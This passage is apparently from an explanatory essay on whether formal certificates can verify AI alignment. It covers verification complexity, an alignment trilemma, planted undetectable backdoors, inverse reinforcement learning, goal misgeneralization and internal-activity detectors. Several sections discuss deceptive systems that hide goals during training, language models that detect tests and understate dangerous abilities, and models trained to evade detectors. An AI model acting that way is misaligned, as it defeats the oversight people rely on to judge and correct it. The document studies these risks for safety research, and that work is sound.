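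VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But some of those properties let only one pixel change, so the result is weaker evidence about coverage than a reader might expect from the network's size.

The vision transformers are the competition's closest match to modern language models, which use the same basic design but have billions of parameters. The test versions have two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With ε = 1/255 and 100 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the properties. Another tool, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. This may be a breakthrough, but there are reasons to doubt it. ACT settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems, and ten of its results elsewhere in the main track were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A program that answered "proved"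 every time would also have scored 100% on the transformer problems, and their makers warn that the set may fail to expose unsound verifiers because they removed almost every case with a known counterexample.

The shares in the table don't estimate coverage, because the makers of several sets left out cases that a simple method could already prove. A better estimate comes from running α,β-CROWN on six networks trained to be certifiable, with 10,000 pictures per network and up to 1,000 seconds per picture. Even on these ordinary test pictures, where coverage should be easiest, the best certified accuracy (the share of pictures with a certified correct answer) was 66% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 35% at 8/255, and 28% for TinyImageNet at 1/255. About 5% of the attempts ran out of time.

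### Why exact verification is hard

An exact verifier has to decide whether any input in a region breaks the specification. This is hard because a network can encode the logic puzzle 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and at least one of them must hold.

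Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 1 if an assignment breaks the example clause and 0 if it satisfies it. With one ReLU for each clause, a network can count the broken clauses. A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, which would be cheating in the puzzle. Two further ReLUs per variable can detect this, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network adds up both kinds of violation. Some input between 0 and 1 brings both totals to zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

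A verifier that answered all such questions quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and so every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The verification problem is also in NP, because someone who knows which ReLUs are active at a counterexample can quickly confirm that one exists by solving a linear problem. It is therefore NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in polynomial time, which is time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size.

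This describes how the worst cases grow, and small cases can be easy. In the 2026 competition, four tools correctly solved all 100 puzzles encoded in a similar way, which had up to 100 variables each.

NP-completeness also does not determine how slow the worst cases have to be. For that, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* as the claim that such puzzles take exponential time in the worst case. The encoding above uses one ReLU per clause and two per variable, and a standard lemma keeps the number of clauses in proportion to the number of variables. The hypothesis therefore implied that exact verification takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs.

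In October 2026 an AI model at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis by finding an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. This removes the support for the last paragraph's argument, and for any other argument that verification must be exponentially slow because 3-SAT is. It does not affect NP-completeness, which depends only on translations between problems. Nor does it establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

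The new algorithm would not necessarily make verification fast, either. Its running time could be less than exponential and still be enormous. The network would also have to be translated into a puzzle, which may be much larger than the network. Suppose a network with n ReLUs became a puzzle with N = n² variables, and the algorithm took 2 to the power N/log N steps. For large networks, this would be slower than trying all 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

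OpenAI's algorithm has no practical use for puzzles of realistic size. Szeider calculated from its parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large. Later algorithms may do better, but verifiers will probably keep improving as they have so far, through tighter bounds and better choices of where to cut.

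Großmann cites a proof that checking simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time solution even if P equals NP. Großmann also stresses that such worst-case results do not mean that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### A trilemma for verifying alignment

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier for alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A complete verifier certifies every system that is aligned over all possible inputs, and a tractable one finishes in polynomial time. Any two of the three are possible together. Reluplex is sound and complete but can take exponential time, bound propagation is sound and tractable but fails to prove some true properties, and a program that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable but not sound.

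The trilemma rests on two theorems. One is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from the NP-completeness of verification, if P ≠ NP. For systems that can run any computer program, it follows from Rice's theorem that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models are not strictly such systems, because their memory and precision are limited.

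The other theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. A verifier can test only a limited number of inputs in polynomial time. For any such set of tests, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same outputs on all of them. The verifier must give both systems the same verdict. A sound verifier has to reject the misaligned system, so it also rejects the aligned one.

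Agarwal illustrates this with a simple system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ can be at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but a verifier cannot tell them apart unless it tests an input between those two values. Any n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide somewhere in the range, so there is always some pair of systems that the tests cannot tell apart.

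But the argument assumes that the verifier can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In the example, a verifier that can see the system's parameters could simply compare θ with 0.05, and it would be sound, complete and almost instant. Bound propagation also uses the parameters, and it covers a continuous region without testing any point in it. For the hand-worked network, a few additions proved that the answer was A at all of the infinitely many levels of stakes from 0 to 10.

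This also undermines Agarwal's claim that the two theorems are independent. Agarwal holds that the second barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, but it might not for a verifier that reads the weights. An exact verifier for ReLU networks could then settle any linear specification over a whole box in polynomial time, and it would have all three properties for that task. The second theorem is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it does not limit proofs.

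Agarwal also reports an experiment that used interval propagation to try to prove that a small network with two inputs gave a score of at least 0.5 throughout a square. The proof succeeded for smaller squares inside this one, up to 49% of the area, and failed at 64% and above. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but there are simpler explanations. The verifier treated each square as a single piece, and dividing it up would have tightened the bounds. In the 2026 competition, several tools settled every problem about much larger networks with two inputs. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may have been false on part of the full square, in which case certifying it would have been a mistake.

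Agarwal defines alignment as a score that depends only on what a system outputs for each input. The theorems therefore apply to any demanding property of a system's outputs and, like certificates, are not specifically about goals in the internal sense.

The first theorem still gives a good reason not to expect a general-purpose verifier that always succeeds, but developers do not need one. They can give up completeness and reject every system that lacks a proof, even if some of the rejected systems are fine. They then need only one good system that their verifier can handle, and they can train for that. Agarwal suggests much the same approach, in which a sound and tractable verifier covers a limited region of expected inputs, but adds that ensuring the region matches the inputs a system actually receives is harder than the verification itself.

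### Networks that only look robust

A theorem from cryptography also limits verifiers that read the weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest trainer can give a client a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input. Someone with a secret key can find these examples easily, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from a robust, honestly trained one.

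The theorem has two main versions. The first covers a client who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It applies to every training method and assumes only that there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, called one-way functions. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The second version covers a client who can also see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a particular way of training simple networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain a similar result for a class of ReLU networks from a different assumption.

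Certificates are still useful when a network might be dishonest, because a sound verifier cannot certify a ball that contains an adversarial example, even one planted deliberately. The theorem instead limits what an efficient verifier can certify. Suppose that an efficient, sound verifier certified many balls for the honest network, with radii large enough to include the hidden examples in the dishonest one. It could not certify those balls for the dishonest network, so counting certificates would distinguish the two networks, which the theorem rules out. The verifier therefore cannot certify many balls that large for the honest network either, even though that network is robust.

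Agarwal's second theorem was meant to establish this kind of limit, and here the limit holds even for verifiers that read every weight, though only for certain networks. The client cannot safely accept a network just because it passed every efficient test, but still has the good option of refusing any network that comes without certificates. An honest trainer can then choose a method whose networks a verifier can handle.

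Goldwasser and colleagues also show that randomized smoothing can provide some protection no matter how the trainer built the classifier, but only if the noise is larger than the hidden changes. A trainer who knows the amount of noise can prepare for larger changes, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Global robustness with abstention

If covering the space ball by ball takes too many certificates, a single proof might cover every input at once. Cullen and colleagues call this global robustness. Designs have this property when they abstain on strips of inputs wide enough to keep any two inputs with different definite answers more than ε apart.

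The usual proof relies on a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance anywhere in the space. Suppose the network abstains whenever its margin is within Kε/2 of zero. Two inputs with different definite answers then have margins more than Kε apart, so the inputs must be more than ε apart.

For the hand-worked network, moving each coordinate by at most δ changes the margin by at most 2δ, so K = 2. With ε = 0.25, the network should abstain whenever the margin lies between −0.25 and 0.25. When x2 = 0 and x1 is positive, that happens for x1 between 0.375 and 0.625. The margin at (1, 0) is 1, so the network still answers A there. This calculation proves the property for every pair of inputs in the plane.

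Global robustness constrains the whole network much more than local certificates do. It rules out sudden changes of behaviour, though it allows gradual ones. The second network, which matches the first inside the ball but ignores the instruction at high stakes, changes its answers so steeply that K rises to 12, which forces it to abstain at (1, 0) as well. But a gentler version that subtracts 2·ReLU(x2 − 3) instead of 10·ReLU(x2 − 3) has K = 4, keeps its answer at (1, 0), and still ignores the instruction once the stakes pass 6.5.

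Cullen and colleagues point out that methods based on Lipschitz constants support fewer network designs and often give smaller certificates than randomized smoothing. The steepest slope anywhere in the space sets the width of the abstention strips everywhere, so the network may have to abstain on many inputs where its answer is stable.

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, reports that the best methods with non-statistical guarantees had stayed at about 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, under straight-line distance, while ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. The classes are far enough apart that a perfect score is possible at the radii researchers use. ReLUs cause part of the gap, because they produce decision boundaries made of flat pieces that meet at corners. The inputs at a fixed distance from a corner form a rounded surface,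 but the region that a Lipschitz certificate covers on such a network normally has a sharp edge there. The certificate therefore fails to certify some inputs near the corner that are far enough from the boundary.

Leino calculates how bad this can get for a right-angled corner. In the small region opposite the corner where certification fails, 21% of the inputs are actually robust if the corner has two dimensions, and over 99% are if it has ten. Extra units in the network can reduce the problem, and Leino proves that smooth curves can remove it: for any decision boundary that a network with smooth curves can represent, some version of the network has certificates exactly where it is robust. This makes smooth networks a promising direction, though the theorem does not provide a way to train one.

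### Guarantees that hold on average

Another option is a guarantee about typical inputs rather than every input. This kind of guarantee puts an upper limit on how often a network violates the specification on inputs drawn from D, the process that produces the inputs the network receives.

If n independent inputs from D produce no violation, then with 95% confidence the violation rate is at most about 3/n. Ten thousand tests without a violation therefore give an upper bound of about 0.03%. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions or the size of the network, so the method works for systems that no verifier can handle. For the same reason, Agarwal counts most current safety evaluations as examples of it.

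A system that certifies each input as it arrives doesn't need a set of certified regions prepared in advance, but certification must succeed at a high rate. A test sample can be used to estimate that rate. For the network with 66% certified accuracy on 10,000 test pictures, the sampling error is about one percentage point. If new pictures come from the same source as the test set, between 65% and 67% of them should be correctly classified and certified. The other third would need different treatment, such as human review.

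An average guarantee does not rule out failure on any particular input. At a violation rate of 0.03%, a system that handles a million requests could still fail 300 times, and the guarantee does not limit how bad those failures are. It also does not protect against attackers, because they choose inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from D. The backdoored classifiers that Goldwasser and colleagues describe would pass, because the inputs that trigger their hidden behaviour almost never occur by chance. The guarantee also stops holding when D changes, so it does not protect against a system that behaves well only during testing.

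### How to measure coverage

Researchers could measure coverage for a particular system by certifying regions around all the inputs it had received up to some date, then recording what share of the next month's inputs fell inside them. Repeating this with ten times as many regions would show how quickly coverage grows. If the inputs lie on a surface with five dimensions, ten times as many examples should reduce the typical distance from a new input to its nearest neighbour by about 37%. With 30 dimensions, the reduction would be only about 7%, and no realistic number of regions would be enough to cover the inputs.

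That would measure coverage of ordinary inputs. To test coverage of rare ones, a separate team could look for plausible situations that lie outside every certified region and would lead to serious harm if the system handled them badly. For a controller with five inputs and known limits, the team should find none, because a proof can cover the full range of inputs. For an image classifier, it would probably find one within minutes. For a general-purpose language model, coverage can't be measured yet, because nobody has described the set of inputs that matter in a form that a verifier could use.

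## Whether behaviour can show what a network aims at

No set of certificates comes close to establishing what a network would answer on every possible input. Even if one did, it might not reveal the network's goal, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

Researchers in reinforcement learning study how to infer goals from behaviour. In this field, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function gives a number to each outcome. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a policy to the reward function behind it. We can frame the problem for a neural network this way by treating its behaviour as a policy and its goal as a reward function.

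### Two goals behind one policy

A delivery robot takes one of two routes each morning. The main road always gets it there at the usual time. The bridge gets it there early on half the days and late on the other half. One reward function gives 4 for arriving early, 1 for arriving at the usual time, and 0 for arriving late. Another swaps the values for early and late, giving 0 for early, 1 for usual, and 4 for late. The table gives the average reward for each route.

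| Reward function | Main road | Bridge, early half the time | Bridge, early nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers early | 1 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Prefers late | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |

Taking the old bridge is optimal under both reward functions, so years of watching the robot take it would not show which one the robot has. Knowing the exact average reward of each route wouldn't help either, because those averages are the same under both functions. After engineers repair the bridge, it gets the robot there early nine times in ten. A robot that recalculates its route will then keep using the bridge if it prefers to be early and switch to the main road if it prefers to be late.

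This matters only if the robot replans its route. A robot with a fixed policy that ignores repairs will cross the bridge whatever its reward function. If its camera can detect the repair, the repaired bridge is just another input, and complete knowledge of the robot's behaviour would already include its response to that input. So knowing the goal helps predict behaviour when the observer has seen the policy in only some environments, or when the system will later revise its policy.

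The ambiguity doesn't depend on chance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that learns to book flights from two of a customer's past choices. The customer strongly prefers non-stop flights and also likes cheap daytime ones. Both times, the customer chose a non-stop flight over flights with a stop. A reward function that gives higher scores to high prices and night flights explains these choices equally well, as long as it penalises stops enough. An assistant with that reward function goes on to book the worst flight on offer.

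### What the theorems assume

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. It considers an agent that behaves perfectly in a known environment, with a reward that depends only on the current situation. The policy is optimal if, in every situation s, its action a* satisfies

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

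for every other action a. Here P gives the chance that an action leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The reward for being in s doesn't appear because it is the same whichever action the agent takes, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides. A reward function that is zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because both sides are then zero. To avoid such useless answers, Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the most. This is a sensible convention, but nothing in the behaviour shows that it picks the right one.

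Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much an optimal policy leaves open. They assume unlimited data from one known environment, and an agent that takes every optimal action some of the time and no others. A second reward function R₂ then fits the same policy if some function Ψ, which gives each situation a value, satisfies

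E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future reward. So anyone can choose values for the situations freely, and then find rewards under which the observed actions just achieve those values and all other actions fall short.

Some of this freedom is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes no decision in any environment, so Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, groups together reward functions that specify the same objective. The problem is reward functions that match in one environment and differ in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that this difference can be arbitrarily large. Even an observer who knows the average value of every action in the old environment can't put limits on the value of an action whose consequences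 change in the new one. For example, if arriving early is worth −13 to the robot and arriving late is worth 17, the old bridge is still worth 2 on average, but the repaired bridge is worth −10. The result requires rewards that depend on what happens after the action, as the robot's do.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a more hopeful result for agents that choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value, including a bonus for keeping choices varied, and λ sets how random the choices are. These probabilities make up the agent's policy. With n situations and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers, and observing the policy leaves n of them undetermined. For 10 situations and 4 actions, that is 10 of the 40 numbers. An observer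 who also sees a policy for the same rewards in a second, sufficiently different environment can recover the rewards up to a constant.

The same idea applies to the robot. With λ = 1, it takes the old bridge on 73% of days under either reward function. After the repair, it takes the bridge on 93% of days if it prefers early arrival and on 35% if it prefers late arrival. Someone who knows λ can calculate from the 73% and 93% that arriving early is worth 4 more than arriving late, and that arriving at the usual time is worth 1 more than arriving late. But this depends on knowing how the robot turns rewards into choices.

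Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They suppose that the observer knows the policy and the environment completely, but not the planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner connects them. The robot might like arriving early and pick the best route, or it might dislike arriving early, with every reward multiplied by −1, and pick the worst route. The second robot takes the bridge before the repair because −2 is worse than −1, and after it because −3.6 is worse than −1. The two robots act alike in every environment, so no further observation can tell them apart.

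Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Describing the robot with reversed rewards takes a program about as long as describing it with the original ones. Other explanations are even simpler, such as an agent with no preferences and a planner that outputs the observed policy regardless. This part of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one can make any explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which reward functions or planners are sensible, and that observation alone cannot supply them.

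This is a serious problem for their purpose, which is to learn what people want. It matters less for someone who only needs to predict what a network will do, because the two robots do the same thing in every environment. The difference would matter if later training improved the planner but left the rewards unchanged. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar danger. If a network plans with a biased reward model, a better model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

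### Networks that learned a different goal

A developer has more evidence about a network than someone watching a stranger has about that person, including the reward used in training. But a network trained on the right reward can still learn a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained networks on video games with computer-generated levels, then changed one feature of the levels. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind later gave more examples, including one with a language model, Gopher. The first four rows of the table are from Langosco and colleagues, and the last two from Shah and colleagues.

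| Task | Training or examples | Test | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Reach some cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line in a maze | Yellow line anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem in 89% of runs |
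| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner that often shows the right order | A partner that shows a wrong order | Followed the partner and kept losing points |
| Evaluate an expression such as x + y − 3 | Ten examples, each with two unknowns | No unknowns | Asked questions such as "What's 6?" |

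In each case the network kept its skills. The network in the coin game, for example, still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies. When Shah and colleagues instead turned the image upside down for the network in the sphere task, it got stuck, which is an ordinary breakdown. They count a failure as a wrongly learned goal only if the network could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits another goal. They define goals by behaviour, so nothing inside the network has to represent the goal.

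The coin result is easy to overstate. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained network got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The paper suggests that the trained network did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. When the trained network missed the coin, it kept running to the right.

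Even "run to the right" was a guess at first, because the network might have been heading for the wall at the end of every level. To test which goal it had, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going. Like the repaired bridge, this experiment created a situation in which the two candidate goals called for different actions.

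Most of these examples came from researchers trying to produce the effect, and Shah and colleagues warn that they are weak evidence of how common it is. Varying the features that stay fixed in training often helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin much more reliably. But the developer has to guess which features of the world will change later, and listing everything that stays fixed throughout training is much harder for a general-purpose system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still treats wrongly learned goals as a concern, even when designers specify the reward perfectly.

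### What certificates would have shown

The coin game is a good test of what certificates would have added. The network chooses its action from the current frame alone, so the formula for a certificate applies directly to its most likely action. Suppose someone had certified that action around every training frame, allowing the brightness of each pixel to change by up to 8/255.

In every training frame the coin lies towards the right-hand end, so a network that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right can choose the same actions on all the frames and could receive the same certificates. Frames with the coin somewhere else would distinguish the two networks, but moving a bright coin changes some pixels by far more than 8/255, so those frames lie outside every certified ball. Langosco and colleagues trained their network for 200 million steps, and even 200 million certificates on training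 frames would not have shown which goal it had learned.

A much larger radius would have been more informative if the ball included a frame in which the coin is behind the player. A network that competently seeks the coin has to turn back in that frame, so no sound verifier could certify that its action stays the same throughout the ball. The network that always runs to the right could receive this certificate, which would prove that it was not seeking the coin.

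Certificates can refute a claim about a network's goal, but they can't confirm one, because ruling out one goal leaves many others that fit the network's behaviour. For example, supporting the claim that a game-playing network seeks a coin would require a proof about how its action changes as the coin moves. That proof needs a different specification from robustness, one that describes every frame in which the coin has moved.

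It is also more useful to choose inputs on which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour than to prove stability on inputs where they would not. Shah and colleagues trained one network with the coin placed at random in the last fifth of each level, and it then found coins anywhere. This modest variety in training achieved more than any number of certificates around the original frames could have.

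### Conduct that depends on signs of testing

So far the difference between training and use has been accidental, but a system could also detect that difference and respond to it. Shah and colleagues point out that a deceptive system, which hides an unwanted goal while people are watching, would behave exactly like a well-intentioned one throughout training, even if the reward were perfect.

By 2026, language models could often detect when someone was testing them, which made the results of safety tests less trustworthy. A model could understate a dangerous ability or hide unwanted tendencies during a test. Certificates around test prompts have the same problem, because they cover only inputs close to prompts that look like tests.

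In this case, though, stability is exactly the property people want. A system's answer to a request should not depend on whether it takes itself to be under test. Write x for the request and c for the surrounding cues, such as the wording of the instructions or the tools on offer. The desired property is

for all c in C, f(x, c) = f(x, c₀),

where C is the set of all cues that might distinguish a test from real use, and c₀ is the set of cues present in the test. This is a robustness certificate in which only the cues may vary. If it held for every request that mattered, good behaviour in tests would carry over to real use, even if nobody knew the system's goal.

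C is hard to write down. Anything in a prompt can be a cue, including the request itself, since some requests hardly ever occur outside tests. Some cues should also affect the answer. For example, a system that handles payments should act differently when a note says the account is a dummy. A specification for text would have to separate the legitimate effects of such facts from the unwanted effect of being watched. Verifiers also can't yet handle models of this size. A narrower version might still be possible for a small controller that receives a test flag as one of its inputs, because the verifier would only have to let the flag vary.

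### If goals are not needed

Supporters of certificates can reply that they do not need to know a network's goal. A common definition of alignment requires an AI system's goals, values and behaviour to match what people intend. But researchers still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so much current work aims only to make systems behave as intended.

This is the strongest reply to the identification problem, and the theorems partly support it. Skalse and colleagues note that most of the ambiguity is harmless when people use a learned reward function only to compute a policy for the same environment. If the old bridge will never change, the robot's owner has no reason to care why the robot takes it. If a network's weights are fixed, someone who knew its answer to every possible input would know how it responds in any environment, old or new.

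The reply also addresses the argument in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) that hidden internal goals are a barrier to certification, separate from the limits on tractable verification behind the trilemma. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes a network's internal activity but none of its outputs. Agarwal infers that a verifier can't read a system's internal goals from its behaviour, and that two systems with identical outputs could differ in how aligned they are. But if two fixed networks give the same output on every possible input, they will behave identically in any new situation. The paper also defines alignment in two incompatible ways. In one place, alignment depends only on what the system computes. In another, it can differ between systems that compute the same thing, and hidden goals are a separate barrier only under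 this definition.

An internal difference between two networks that behave identically could matter in one case, when the networks are trained further. Two networks can compute the same function with weights of different sizes, and further training may then change their behaviour in different ways. A developer who relies on a proof about behaviour therefore has to repeat the proof after every update.

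Accepting the reply makes certificates the right kind of statement, since a proof about outputs is then a proof about alignment itself. But it also gives up the main advantage of knowing a goal, which is being able to predict what a system will do in situations nobody has examined. Someone who knows that the robot prefers to arrive early can predict what it will do at a bridge that doesn't exist yet. Without that knowledge, every situation that matters needs its own proof or has to fall inside a region that someone has proved safe. The case for certificates then depends entirely on coverage and on the specification, and nobody knows how to supply either for a general-purpose system.

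### Proofs about internal activity

Looking inside the network might reduce this burden. Christiano argues that training builds the competence needed for a malign failure only in parts of a network that do something during training. The part that would drive such a failure should therefore be active on ordinary training inputs too, even if its effects there are harmless. If so, a good enough reading of the network's internal activity on familiar inputs could reveal what its behaviour on them doesn't. Christiano calls the argument extremely subtle and warns that it could easily go wrong. Some developers now use readings of internal activity to supplement their alignment tests or to monitor models in use, though it is unclear how far these improve on simpler methods.

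A detector of this kind takes the activity of some layer and outputs a reading, such as "this answer is deceptive". The layers up to that layer, together with the detector, form a network, so a verifier can certify the reading just as it certifies an answer.

The small network from the hand-worked certificate shows what this would prove. Its two ReLUs output

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2),

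and the network adds them and subtracts 1. As before, x2 measures how much money is at stake. When both ReLUs are active, h1 − h2 equals 2·x2, so a researcher might build a detector that signals "high stakes" whenever h1 − h2 is above 1, which is meant to happen when x2 is above 0.5. At the point (1, 0.75) the difference is 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5, and the detector signals. If each input can move by 0.1, h1 is at least 1.55 and h2 is at most 0.45, so the difference is at least 1.1. This certifies the signal throughout the ball.

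But the detector can also be certified where it is wrong. At the point (0, 0.9) the stakes are high, but h2 is zero and h1 is only 0.9, so the detector gives no signal. Within a radius of 0.04, h1 is at most 0.98, so a certificate guarantees that the detector gives no signal anywhere in that ball. The researcher took h1 − h2 to measure the stakes, which it does only while both ReLUs are active, and the proof doesn't cover that interpretation.

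Agarwal's swapped neurons can also make a detector fail. Swapping h1 and h2 leaves every output of the small network unchanged, because the network adds them, but the detector now computes −1.5 at (1, 0.75) and gives no signal. A certified detector therefore can't be reused on another network, even one that behaves identically, unless someone works out again what each part does.

A researcher can at least look up the stakes and compare them with the reading, but nobody has a list of large models with their true goals to check a goal detector against. The coin game shows how misleading an apparently ideal reading can be. The network had one output that chose the action and another that estimated future reward, and the two shared most of their layers. The reward estimate is about as close to a built-in statement of a goal as a network gets. Langosco and colleagues compared this estimate across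 950 images. It was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

The estimate correctly suggested that the network was not pursuing the coin, but it was wrong about what the network would do instead. When the wall became permeable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the network ran through the wall every time. Someone who treated the estimate as the network's goal would have predicted that the network would stop at the wall. A certificate on the estimate would have made this wrong prediction more stable without making it more accurate.

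Developers might also train networks to avoid producing alarming internal readings. Shah and colleagues suggest using such readings to select models that give good answers for good reasons, and to penalise deception, but they add that the resulting model could deceive the detector as well. A certificate would rule out the possibility that small changes to the input hide the signal, but further training could still hide it.

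Proofs about internal activity may be more useful for the problem of perceived testing. Suppose researchers find a direction in a layer's activity that tracks whether the model classifies its situation as a test. For a given request, they could try to prove that the model's answer stays the same as the activity moves along that direction from one extreme to the other. Covering a single dimension would be fairly easy, and they would not have to list all the cues that suggest a test. The proof would still depend on finding the right direction. If the layer also encoded the same information elsewhere, the model's behaviour could change in real use without contradicting the proof.

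Another way to combine interpretability with proof is to translate an algorithm the network has learned into ordinary code, which people can read and verify. Someone then has to show that the code matches the network on the inputs that matter, which brings back the problem of coverage. None of these methods can yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of leading models.

### How to test a goal detector

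A blind trial could show whether a network's internal activity reveals goals that can't be seen in its behaviour. One team would train networks on the coin game, half with the coin always at the end and half with the coin in varying places, and select fifty from each half that all play the original levels equally well. A second team would receive the weights and the original levels, but no levels with the coin moved, and would predict which networks will go for the coin when it is moved. Guessing would get about 50 right, and 60 or more would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. Running the trial with and without certificates on the detector's readings would show whether the certificates improve the predictions.

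A harder trial would use language models that one team had secretly trained to act differently when a prompt looks like a test. A second team would try to detect this training using only prompts that look like tests. The first team would then train the models to avoid detection, and both teams would repeat the trial. If the detectors still worked, it would be worth proving that their readings are stable. A certificate for a detector that failed would only guarantee that its wrong readings are stable.

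## Whether local certificates can be chained into a guarantee of safe conduct

A certificate concerns a single answer, but a network in use gives many answers, and each can change the inputs that follow. A steering command moves the car, for example, and the next camera frame shows the road from the new position. Engineers call such a system a closed loop. Safe conduct means staying safe however many times the loop repeats. Guaranteeing this with certificates requires a way to join proofs about single answers into a proof about the whole sequence.

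### A chain that works

A cart runs on a straight track that ends at −1 and 1, and it must not run off either end. Once a second, a network reads the cart's position x and outputs a push u. The position then changes to

x′ = x + u + w,

where w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A verifier has proved limits on the push for three stretches of track.

| Position x | Proved limits on u | Resulting x + u |
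|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to −0.2 | 0 to 0.8 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | −0.8 to 0 |

These proofs let the output vary within limits, so they are slightly more general than robustness certificates, but bound propagation can supply both.

Wherever the cart is on the track, x + u lies between −0.8 and 0.8. If w is never larger than 0.2 in either direction, the next position lies between −1 and 1. The cart is then still on the track, so the same three proofs apply at every later step, and the cart never runs off. Engineers call a set of states forward-invariant if the system cannot leave it.

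The proof fails for any larger disturbance. A cart at 1 that gets the weakest permitted push, −0.2, and a gust of 0.21 ends up at 1.01. A particular network may still be safe in such wind by pushing harder than the limits require, but these certificates don't establish that.

Three short calculations cover an unlimited number of steps. The chain also makes coverage easier, because the certificates need to cover only the states the system can reach, and the chain proves that the system cannot reach any others.

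The proof needed more than local certificates. The certificates had to cover the whole track, because if they left out the stretch from 0.90 to 0.91, a network could output a push of 1 there and send the cart off the end. Someone also had to know the law of motion. If an engineer wired the motor backwards, the position would change to x − u + w, and every network with these certificates would drive a cart at 1 to at least 1.2 in still air. Finally, someone had to specify which states are unsafe, and the proof rules out only those states.

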